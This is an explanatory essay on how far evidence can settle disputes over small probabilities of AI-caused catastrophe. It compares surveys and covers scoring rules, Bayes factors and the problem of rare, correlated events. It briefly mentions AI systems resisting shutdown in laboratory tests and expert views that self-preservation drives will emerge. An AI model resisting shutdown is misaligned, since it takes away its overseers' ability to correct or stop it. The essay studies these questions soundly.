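# Why disputes over small probabilities of catastrophe resist resolution by evidence

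## What is disputed and what evidence would have to do

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often estimate, as a percentage, the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. These estimates differ enormously, among specialists as well as the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives the extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero.

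Estimates also differ between groups. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a similar question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10.0%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. On their most general wording, the median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

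### Disagreement about the question

Part of the gap between these groups comes from what they were answering.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI advances | None | 10.0% | 10.2% |
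| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same as for the 1,321 | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The summit's question did not mention AI, and at least one respondent had nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation in mind. The word "disempowerment" was more ambiguous. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others said they would not count a future in which AIs ran things and human values survived. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different numbers. The researchers' survey has the same weakness. Its lead, Katja Grace, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that nobody knows how much of the stated probability refers to literal extinction.

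Other well-known estimates concern still other events. The researcher in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from September 2026, was talking about everyone dying. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about the death of more than 10% of the world's population, a catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

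Wording can also make answers inconsistent. In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for AI causing extinction at all, although the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more probable. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency was between groups rather than within any one person's answers. The same survey asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately asked the same about every occupation. The aggregate forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of about 70 years between two descriptions of nearly the same thing.

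A more radical worry is that people may write "5%" to mean "very unlikely". In one experiment, participants who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than others had. AI Impacts replies that a respondent who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that many of the researchers gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as a tiny number. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. This last point is weaker, because those researchers may have thought about the subject because they were already worried. Still, taking "5%" to mean roughly 5% seems sound for people with quantitative training.

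### Disagreement about the answer

Most of the spread remains even when everyone answers the same question. The 1,321 researchers in the table's third row all read the same sentence, and by Kauk's calculation the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The language models agreed far more closely. Kauk gave them the researchers' question word for word, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The agreement among these 241 models should not be treated as a consensus of experts, because models trained on the same sources can give similar answers without independently assessing the risk. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models probably learned from published polls, including the one whose question they were answering. Newer models' answers clustered more tightly, which shared training data could also explain.

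Selection affects the estimates from the human groups. People who think AI poses little danger seldom build a career on preventing it, so participants at a summit on existential risk will give high estimates whatever the actual risk is. The researchers' survey is less exposed to this bias. Its invitation did not mention risk, and the median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. However, only 15% of the people contacted took part.

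People who understand the question in the same way can still disagree about whether AI will be controllable. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered around two views. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, so talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent, and drives towards self-preservation will emerge as systems become more capable. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. The sample contained only about ten safety researchers, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern suggests that a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on a set of connected beliefs and will not move much unless those beliefs change.

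Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. About 63% of the sample knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as staying switched on. Not knowing the arguments may keep concern low, or people who see no danger may not read about it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of a Harvard audience. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk on the case that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Kestin then raised objections in a conversation with him. The audience was polled before and after, using the researchers' question with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median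 rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Hearing the arguments evidently moves newcomers, as Field's explanation would predict. But most of the experts did not change their estimates, and before the talk, people familiar with the subject had given estimates similar to those of people who were not. This was a self-selected audience at a single event, but the results give little reason to hope that people who already know the arguments will converge by hearing them again.

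### One per cent against five

Two such people might put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and 5%. Neither figure is unusual. The researchers' median was 5%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who are generalists with top records on short-range questions, gave a median chance below 1% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and above 1% that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then. Each person could see the other's estimate as reasonable, but for an event that would kill all eight billion people alive, the gap is the difference between 80 million and 400 million expected deaths.

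A 1% risk of catastrophe is about 3,000 times the lightning figure above, and much larger than the minute probabilities that Pascal's wager allows. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that one should believe in God however small the chance that God exists, because the reward would be infinite. When the stakes are infinite, the size of the chance doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. Whether a 1% risk is really 5% is an ordinary question about probability, but it is hard to find evidence that would answer it.

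### The tools for comparing beliefs with the world

A probability of this kind is a *degree of belief*. Someone who gives a friend a 20% chance of arriving late is as confident that the friend will be late as they would be of drawing a red ball from a bag of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. The friend's arrival time doesn't have to be random for this probability to make sense.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A single day can't show whether she is well calibrated. A well-calibrated forecast can also be unhelpful. If she gives the local average chance of rain every morning, she will be well calibrated over the years, but her forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

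A *proper scoring rule* grades each forecast against the outcome and gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports what she believes. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. If she believes that rain is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it is 0.30. Without the squaring, her expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would have a reason to overstate. The log score, another proper rule, takes the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and its penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. Both rules require resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcomes are known.

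When there are no forecasts to score, people use frequencies. If 12 of the last 60 trains on a line ran late, the *base rate* of lateness is 20%. But if six of the 12 Friday evening trains ran late, the rate for those trains is 50%. The estimate for a train this Friday evening therefore depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases to which the new case is compared.

The last tool, the *Bayes factor*, measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Suppose a home test for an infection is positive for 80% of people who have it and 2% of people who do not. A positive result is then 40 times as probable if you are infected, so its Bayes factor is 40. To update the odds of infection, you multiply them by this number. Someone who began with a 5% chance of infection, or odds of 1 to 19, now has odds of 40 to 19, or about a 68% chance.

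A Bayes factor compares a particular pair of hypotheses. Kestin and Soares report one of 3,734 to 1 (they call it a likelihood ratio), based on 29 of the 35 listeners who changed their answer having raised it. That figure is a little high, since they compared even odds of rising and falling with the proportion that best fitted the data. It is strong evidence that listeners tended to raise their answers, but it is no evidence about AI, because a persuasive talk can move an audience whether or not its thesis is true.

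### When evidence can settle a dispute

Evidence can settle a dispute only if the two sides expected different observations and both can see the result in time.

The first condition is hard to meet because someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe this century at 5% and someone who puts it at 1% both expect the century to pass without one. Neither will be surprised if it does. A catastrophe would count in favour of the higher estimate, but too late for anyone to use the evidence, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

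Two people who start with different probabilities of catastrophe can still disagree after interpreting new evidence in the same way. Suppose both agree that some event is 5.2 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. When the event occurs, the first person moves from 1% to 5%, and the second moves from 5% to about 22%. Their odds still differ by the same factor as before. Overwhelming evidence would bring both close to 0% or to 100%, where the remaining difference hardly matters. Weaker evidence will not settle the dispute unless it bears on the reasons they started with different probabilities, such as whether capable systems will resist being switched off.

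The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues contains a natural experiment of this sort. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the aggregate forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. On the two extinction questions asked in both years, the medians stayed at 5% and 10%, and the means moved by about a percentage point or less. On a looser question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Different people answered in the two years, and few answered the extinction questions in 2022, so the survey could have missed small changes. But a surprise big enough to bring the forecast arrival of human-level AI forward by 13 years left the typical estimate of extinction risk unchanged. One explanation is that optimists and pessimists had never disagreed about anything that faster progress would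 reveal.

The requirement that both sides can see the observation excludes secret evidence and also results that the two sides interpret differently. If an AI system resists shutdown in a laboratory test, one person may see an early warning and the other an artefact of a contrived set-up. Unless they agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence, they lack a shared observation even though they watched the same test.

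### Uncheckable, unjustified, useless

Critics often say that these percentages can't be checked, have no justification and are useless, as if these three separate claims were one complaint.

A forecast about 2100 may have good reasons behind it even though nobody can score it today. If a deck of cards is shuffled and burned unseen, nobody will ever check whether the top card was the ace of spades, but a probability of 1 in 52 is still as well justified as almost any could be. Conversely, anyone can check a forecast of a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, but it is unjustified if it is based on a dream. Without a score, though, people have to judge the forecast about 2100 by its reasons alone, and a wrong number will last as long as a right one.

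Whether the estimates are useful is a separate question. AI Impacts largely accepts the objection that AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future, and says their answers are rough and probably not reliable forecasts. It defends asking them anyway for two reasons. First, many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey showed this to be false. Second, a government deciding whether to speed up or restrain a technology relies on some guess about the harms, even if nobody writes it down. Both points are good, but neither makes 5% better supported than 1%. Defenders of the numbers sometimes treat the need for some estimate as a reason to be confident in the one they have.

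Suppose a walker guesses that a snow bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing. She has no record of that bridge to consult and could not defend 5% against 3%, but her guess is still good enough for deciding to take a longer route. Her companion, who guesses 1%, would also take the longer route.

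## How many resolved forecasts separate 1% from 5%

A century without a catastrophe would favour the 1% estimate over the 5% estimate by a Bayes factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would then be 51% confident in the lower one. Splitting the century into a hundred yearly questions provides no more evidence, because the yearly factors multiply to the same 1.04.

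A track record on other questions might be better evidence. Suppose two forecasters predict a long list of rare but not catastrophic events, such as the failure of a particular bank within a year, and one gives every event a 1% chance while the other gives 5%. For simplicity, assume the events are independent and equally likely. How many questions must resolve before we can tell which forecaster is right?

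### The evidence in one question

Each bank failure moves the odds towards the 5% forecaster by a factor of 5, because that forecaster gave failure five times the probability that the other did. A survival moves them towards the 1% forecaster by a factor of only 1.04, so it takes about 39 survivals to cancel one failure.

The 1% forecast can still be ahead after a failure. If one bank in 100 fails, the evidence favours 1% over 5% by about 12 to 1, because a 5% chance of failure would produce five failures on average.

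If no bank fails, each question multiplies the Bayes factor favoring 1% over 5% by 1.042, and it passes 20 to 1 at the 73rd question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the general formula for safety tests of AI models, where the event is a harmful output. The number of clean results needed is roughly ln(K)/(p(1 − r)), where ln is the natural logarithm, K is the desired Bayes factor, p is the higher of the two rates and r is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher, so the number grows in proportion to 1/p. In Kaur's example, 520 test prompts without a harmful output shift the odds between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

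Neither forecaster can count on a clean run. Even if 1% is right, the chance of getting through 73 questions without an event is only 48%. A better guide is the average evidence per question, counting events and non-events in the proportions in which they occur. Bayes factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the averages are:

- if 1% is true, 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) − 0.01 × ln 5 = 0.0408 − 0.0161 = 0.0247 in favour of 1%;
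- if 5% is true, 0.05 × ln 5 − 0.95 × ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.0413 in favour of 5%.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, which is 3.00. Dividing by the averages gives about 121 questions if 1% is true and 73 if 5% is true. (The match with the 73 clean results above is a coincidence.)

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its running total limits how much any analysis can learn from the data. Lee (2026) proves such a limit in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* for a different problem, determining which of two AI models people prefer. If the total is too small, no test can reliably distinguish a real preference from chance. When all types of question are about equally informative, choosing the questions more cleverly doesn't help.

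The 121 is an average, and with so few events the result depends heavily on luck. If the true probability is 1%, the record after 121 questions reaches 20 to 1 only if at most one event has occurred, and the chance of that is 66%. There is a 12% chance of three or more events, and exactly three would leave the odds almost even.

### A test fixed in advance

The two forecasters could instead agree beforehand on a number of questions and a rule for reading the result. If they want no more than a 5% chance of error whichever of them is right, they need at least 181 questions. With 181, they accept 5% if five or more of the events occur and 1% otherwise. The chance of error is then 3.6% if 1% is correct and 4.9% if 5% is correct.

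| Events in 181 questions | Chance if 1% is true | Chance if 5% is true | Bayes factor | Better log score | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 0.01% | 1,746 for 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 29.6% | 0.09% | 335 for 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 27.0% | 0.4% | 64 for 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12 for 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 3.1% | 2.4 for 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 5.7% | 2.2 for 5% | 5% | 1% |
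| 6 | 0.8% | 8.9% | 11 for 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 11.7% | 60 for 5% | 5% | 5% |

The 5% error rates describe the test before anyone sees the results, and the results themselves can be much weaker or stronger evidence than those rates imply. Under either hypothesis, there is roughly a one in ten chance of seeing four or five events, and either count leaves the odds near 2 to 1. The forecasters' agreed rule would still produce a verdict, but they would have hardly any reason to believe it and should ask more questions.

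The table needs only the number of events because nothing else in the record matters. With the same forecast on every question, it makes no difference which banks failed or in what order. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, give the algebra for forecasts of whether an earthquake will strike each cell of a map. The difference between two forecasters' average scores is a straight-line function of the share of cells where an earthquake occurs. For forecasts of 1% and 5%, the lead of the 1% forecaster per question is:

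- on the log score, 0.0412 − 1.651 × the frequency of events;
- on the Brier score, 0.0024 − 0.08 × the frequency of events.

The 1% forecaster's lead disappears at an event frequency of about 2.5% under the log score and exactly 3% under the Brier score. Five events in 181 questions is a frequency of 2.8%, which is between those thresholds, so the 5% forecaster does better under the log score and the 1% forecaster does better under the Brier score.

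More data wouldn't necessarily remove the disagreement. If the true chance were 2.8%, the Brier score would eventually favor the 1% forecast and the log score the 5% forecast, and they would continue to do so as more forecasts resolved. Both rules are proper, but proper rules can rank two wrong forecasts differently. The Brier score depends on absolute distance, and 2.8% is closer to 1% than to 5%. The log score depends more on ratios, and 5% is less than twice 2.8%, while 2.8% is nearly three times 1%.

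*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for tournaments about existential risk because it is more sensitive to differences between low probabilities. That is a good reason when forecasts vary from question to question. In the simple case here, the choice of rule only moves the dividing line between about 4.5 and about 5.4 events, and it can't extract more information from the same count.

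Rarer events require many more questions. If the rival forecasts are 0.1% and 0.5%, an event still shifts the odds between them by a factor of 5, but a non-event now shifts them by a factor of only 1.004. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 1,249 questions on average if 0.1% is true and 739 if 0.5% is true. The fixed test needs about 1,830 questions, and its result still depends on whether there are five events. These question counts are about ten times those for 1% and 5%, because the test needs about as many events and they happen a tenth as often.

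### A hundred million questions, or a hundred thousand

These figures are small compared with a well-known estimate by two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters can overstate small risks without this ever showing in their track records. In its thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Both know the true chance of every event. F always reports it, and G does the same but never reports less than 1%.

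Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F, the better forecaster, would need to answer on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better result with the log score, and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks, "it is simply empirically undetectable".

Their derivation is in a footnote. Write ε for G's floor, here 0.01.

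1. The floor matters only for events with a true chance below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the questions.
2. On those questions, F's expected advantage is of order ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all questions, the advantages shrink to order ε² and ε³.
4. The variance of the forecasters' scores is about 0.1 under both rules, so after N questions the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N).
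5. For F's superiority to show, this standard deviation must be much smaller than the advantage. N must therefore be of order 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε = 0.01, these come to 10⁸ and 10¹².

The first three steps are correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if true chances are spread evenly, a forecaster who never goes below a floor t or above 1 − t loses exactly −t − ln(1 − t) in log score per question. G has a floor but no ceiling, so it loses half as much, roughly ε²/4, or about 0.000025 per question. Its loss in Brier score is ε³/3.

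The problem comes from the variance in step 4. That variance is correct when forecasters answer different questions, where F may score worse simply because F's questions were closer to coin tosses. In that design, the footnote slightly understates the number of questions needed because it drops constant factors. Keeping them raises the number to about two billion for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score.

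But forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts, and so get identical scores, on 99% of them. Only the other 1% would add noise to the comparison. The variance of the difference in their log scores would fall from 0.5 per question to about 0.000025, and the number of questions needed would fall by the same factor of about 20,000, to about 108,000.

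That figure assumes that the total difference in scores has a bell-shaped distribution. The actual distribution is lopsided because it depends on a handful of rare events, and allowing for this raises the requirement to about 137,000. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 100,000.

| Questions needed for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
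| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 137,000 | 100,000 |

The comparison can be made with far fewer than 100,000 questions. Of the 108,000 in the simpler calculation, only about 1,100 concern events with a true chance below 1%, and all the evidence comes from those. Someone who wanted to detect G's error could ask only about events that F puts below 1%, and would need between 1,000 and 1,400 questions.

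A larger exaggeration is easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine one forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million, and they say that no scoring rule adequately penalises an overestimate of that size. If the two forecasters gave those probabilities to a list of comparable questions, 299 resolutions without an event would favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, while a single event would favour the higher one by 10,000 to 1. G is hard to catch because G's error is so small, a forecast of 1% for an event with a true chance of 0.5%.

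Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the log score encourages people to exaggerate. They say that because its penalty for a mistaken zero is infinite, a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report the high end. This does not follow from the rule. Someone who thinks 1% and 5% are equally likely to be the true chance gets the best expected log score by reporting the average, 3%, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in another footnote. If the range is lopsided, the average can be far above the median, but it is still the probability that the forecaster assigns to the event.

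### What survives of the objection

The thought experiment's numbers are wrong for a shared set of questions, but its practical warning holds for most existing track records. The best-known come from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored, where the superforecasters became known. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers deliberately chose questions that were neither obvious nor hopeless to forecast, about events that experts had judged to be between 10% and 90% likely. The tournaments produced more than 400 such questions in four years, which would be more than enough for the 181-question test if they had been about rare events. But F and G would have given identical answers to every question in that range, so their records would have been the same.

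Machine-written questions could help supply enough resolved forecasts, but they won't necessarily be about rare events. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system that generated 1,499 questions, 29% of which resolved as "yes". Testing forecasts of 1% requires questions that will nearly always resolve as "no", and forecasters willing to answer them.

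Real forecasters also differ in skill on everyday questions, and this can hide how well they forecast rare events. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the outcome of every rare-event question perfectly but gives 50% on all the others, and gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% frequency but is moderately good at the even-chance questions, and gets about 0.10, which is better. Anyone choosing between them by overall score would therefore consult the wrong person about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a better overall record is no reason to trust someone's small probabilities. Scoring the low forecasts separately solves this problem.

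Wrongly recorded answers are a more serious problem, because more data doesn't fix them. A few questions in any large set resolve incorrectly, through ambiguous wording or a careless check. Paleka and colleagues show that with such errors, honest forecasts no longer get the best expected log score. A forecaster who reports a true chance of 0.01% receives an enormous penalty when someone mistakenly records the event as having happened, while a more cautious forecaster receives a much smaller one. By their formula, never forecasting below 1% improves the expected score once about one answer in 400 is wrong. Beyond that point, G would be expected to beat F, and adding questions would make that result more certain.

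Actual error rates are higher than one in 400. Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1–5% for a system that resolved questions using an AI search tool. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a manual check of a sample of automatic resolutions, which found two wrong yes-or-no answers and two questions that the system should have cancelled.

Errors of this size would also reverse the result of a comparison between 1% and 5% forecasts. Suppose the true chance is 1% and a random 2% of answers are recorded backwards. Nearly all the mistakes turn a "no" into a "yes", because nearly all the true answers are "no". The recorded frequency of events is then about 3%. The 5% forecast gets the better log score whenever that frequency is above 2.5%, so the 5% forecaster would win in the long run despite being wrong. An error rate of about 1.5% is enough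 to cause this, so testing small probabilities requires far more careful record-keeping than testing even chances. Because there are so few events, the easiest safeguard is to have a person check every "yes".

### When outcomes move together

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, have a common probability and are numerous enough. The assumption of a common probability matters least. If some banks are more likely to fail than others but the average chance of failure is 1%, the two forecasters' expected scores don't change, since each gives every bank the same probability. But the average has to be over the events that people care about, and we can't tell from these calculations whether skill at forecasting bank failures carries over to catastrophes.

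Whether the questions are independent matters far more. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each bank has a 0.5% chance of failing, but that in the tenth a financial crisis raises the chance to 5.5%. The long-run average is exactly 1%, so the 1% forecaster is right. If all 181 questions fall in a crisis year, about ten banks will fail, and anyone who treats the questions as independent will calculate odds of more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of the 5% forecaster. But those failures all come from a single crisis year, which has a one in ten chance of occurring under the correct forecast.

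Statisticians measure this with a correlation coefficient, ρ, which is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always coincide. If questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between any two in the same group, the effective sample size is the number of questions divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Kaur applies this correction, known as the design effect, to test prompts for AI models. In the banking example, ρ is about 0.023, so if one bank fails, the chance that any other given bank fails in the same year rises from 1% to more than 3%. The 181 questions, all from one year, therefore provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

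Adding banks to the list soon stops helping. Lee notes that when every pair of observations has the same correlation ρ, the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ, which for the banks is 44 a year. By this measure, even with unlimited banks, the forecasters would need more than four years of results to match 181 independent questions. With 50 banks a year, they would need about eight years and nearly 400 questions.

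Large question sets often contain many questions whose answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues examined 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, and found that 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict. Those questions used two templates, both about whether some kind of violence in some country would increase, so one regional war could settle many of them. A pandemic or a presidential election could also settle many questions that seem to have little in common.

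Correlation between questions also distorts the ranking of forecasters. In a second example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden toss of a fair coin determines whether every later toss has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. An honest forecaster gives each toss 50% and averages −0.69 per question on the log score (higher is better). A gambler who assumes that the later tosses favour heads averages −0.64 if that is right and −0.87 if it is wrong, and one who assumes tails gets the reverse. After enough tosses, one gambler will almost certainly be first and the other last, with the honest forecaster second. The winner appears skilled only because one lucky guess about the hidden toss raised their average across hundreds of questions.

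Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each, so that no single hidden event determines all the results. This is slow for rare events. Questions about accidents with AI systems in a given year, for instance, might all depend on how capable that year's models were and how widely people used them. Five hundred such questions could amount to only a few independent observations, and the forecasters would have to wait for other years to get more.

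## What statistics has proved about scoring rare events

Seismologists, economists and bank regulators also have to compare forecasts of rare events, and statisticians have worked out how much anyone can learn from such comparisons. Some of their results concern yes-or-no events, such as an earthquake striking one cell of a map. Others concern forecasts of a whole range of outcomes, such as tomorrow's loss on the stock market, and only some of those results apply to whether a catastrophe will happen.

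### Declaring a winner among earthquake forecasts

Calculating the Bayes factors for bank failures required assuming that one of the two forecasts was exactly right. Serafini and colleagues use a method that doesn't need this assumption. They use the number of earthquakes to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency, which is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. They convert this into an interval for the expected difference between the two forecasts' scores, and declare a preference only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero.

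They try this at a true probability of 0.1% per cell, close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. One forecast gives every cell the correct 0.1%, and the other gives a third of that. With 10,000 cells, the method prefers the correct forecast 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the log score. It almost never prefers the wrong one, so in most cases it reaches no verdict. The same rule gives these figures for other map sizes:

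| Cells | Expected number with an earthquake | Verdict for the correct forecast, Brier score | Verdict for the correct forecast, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 13% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 21% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 36% | 53% |

An 80% chance of a correct verdict takes about 58,000 cells with the Brier score and 40,000 with the log score.

The method is very cautious. If one of the two forecasts must be right, 12 earthquakes in 10,000 cells favour the higher one by about 680 to 1, yet the Brier interval still includes zero. A rule that required only a Bayes factor of 20 to 1 would pick the correct forecast 67% of the time instead of 21%. The interval method requires more evidence because the true frequency could be anything, including values near the point where both forecasts score equally well. Two people who disagree over whether a probability is 1%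 or 5% may both be wrong, so the interval fits their situation better than the Bayes factor does.

The exact interval doesn't work for real maps, because each cell has its own probability. Serafini and colleagues simulated earthquakes from an actual five-year forecast for Italy, with 8,993 cells, and tried the usual bell-curve approximation instead. For the Brier score, its intervals were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide.

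They also found that the "parimutuel gambling" score, once common in earthquake forecasting, was improper. Forecasters bet on each cell and the winners share the stakes, so each forecaster's reward depends on the other forecasts. The score is proper when two forecasters play only each other, but it can reward departures from the true probability when three or more play, or when each plays separately against a common reference forecast. With a reference forecast of 0.5%, 10,000 cells and a true chance of 0.1%, the score favored a forecast that was three times too low in 33% of cases and the correct one in practically none. A contest on catastrophic risk that paid people for beating the crowd in this way could reward them for saying zero whenever the crowd's estimate was too high.

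### A hundred ordinary questions

Comparisons of forecasters can be inconclusive even when events are common. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a simulation with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A perfect forecaster reported each probability exactly, and others reported it with random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. With 50 questions, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with errors half as large did so about 24% of the time.

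When probabilities are small, the difference between two forecasters can matter even if 100 questions can't separate them. One reader of the post suggested that perhaps such a difference doesn't matter, which may be true of many everyday questions. But the simulation measured errors in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the gap between 1% and 5% is as wide as the gap between 50% and 84%. If the true chance were 1%, it would take 121 questions on average to give 20 to 1 odds against a forecaster who said 5%, compared with about ten against a forecaster who said 84% when the true chance was 50%.

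### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why it is a mistake to trust someone about the next crisis because they predicted the last one, as people often do. In their simulation, three forecasters predict 10,000 numerical outcomes. The first makes the best possible use of the available information. The second knows only how the outcomes vary in the long run. The third, the "extremist", has the same information as the first but always adds 2.5 standard deviations to the forecast.

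| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% | Log-score penalty, all outcomes | Log-score penalty, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run pattern only | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. An outcome usually gets into the top 5% partly through unforeseeable chance, so even the best forecasts look too low in hindsight. The extremist's constant exaggeration happens to make up the difference. If the outcomes were easy to predict, this advantage would disappear.

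Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The best of four models over all quarters was one that let volatility change over time, but a simpler model with constant volatility looked better over the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth. When they looked only at quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible.

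This result applies fully to yes-or-no questions. If only the bank failures counted, a 5% forecast would always beat a 1% forecast, and a 100% forecast would beat both, whatever the true chance. The L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, and in 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public, though the scientists were later acquitted. A single earthquake can't show that an estimate of 0.1% was wrong, even if the estimate looks absurd afterward.

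Selecting cases by their forecasts, such as scoring only the low ones, does not cause this problem as long as the scoring includes cases where the event did not happen.

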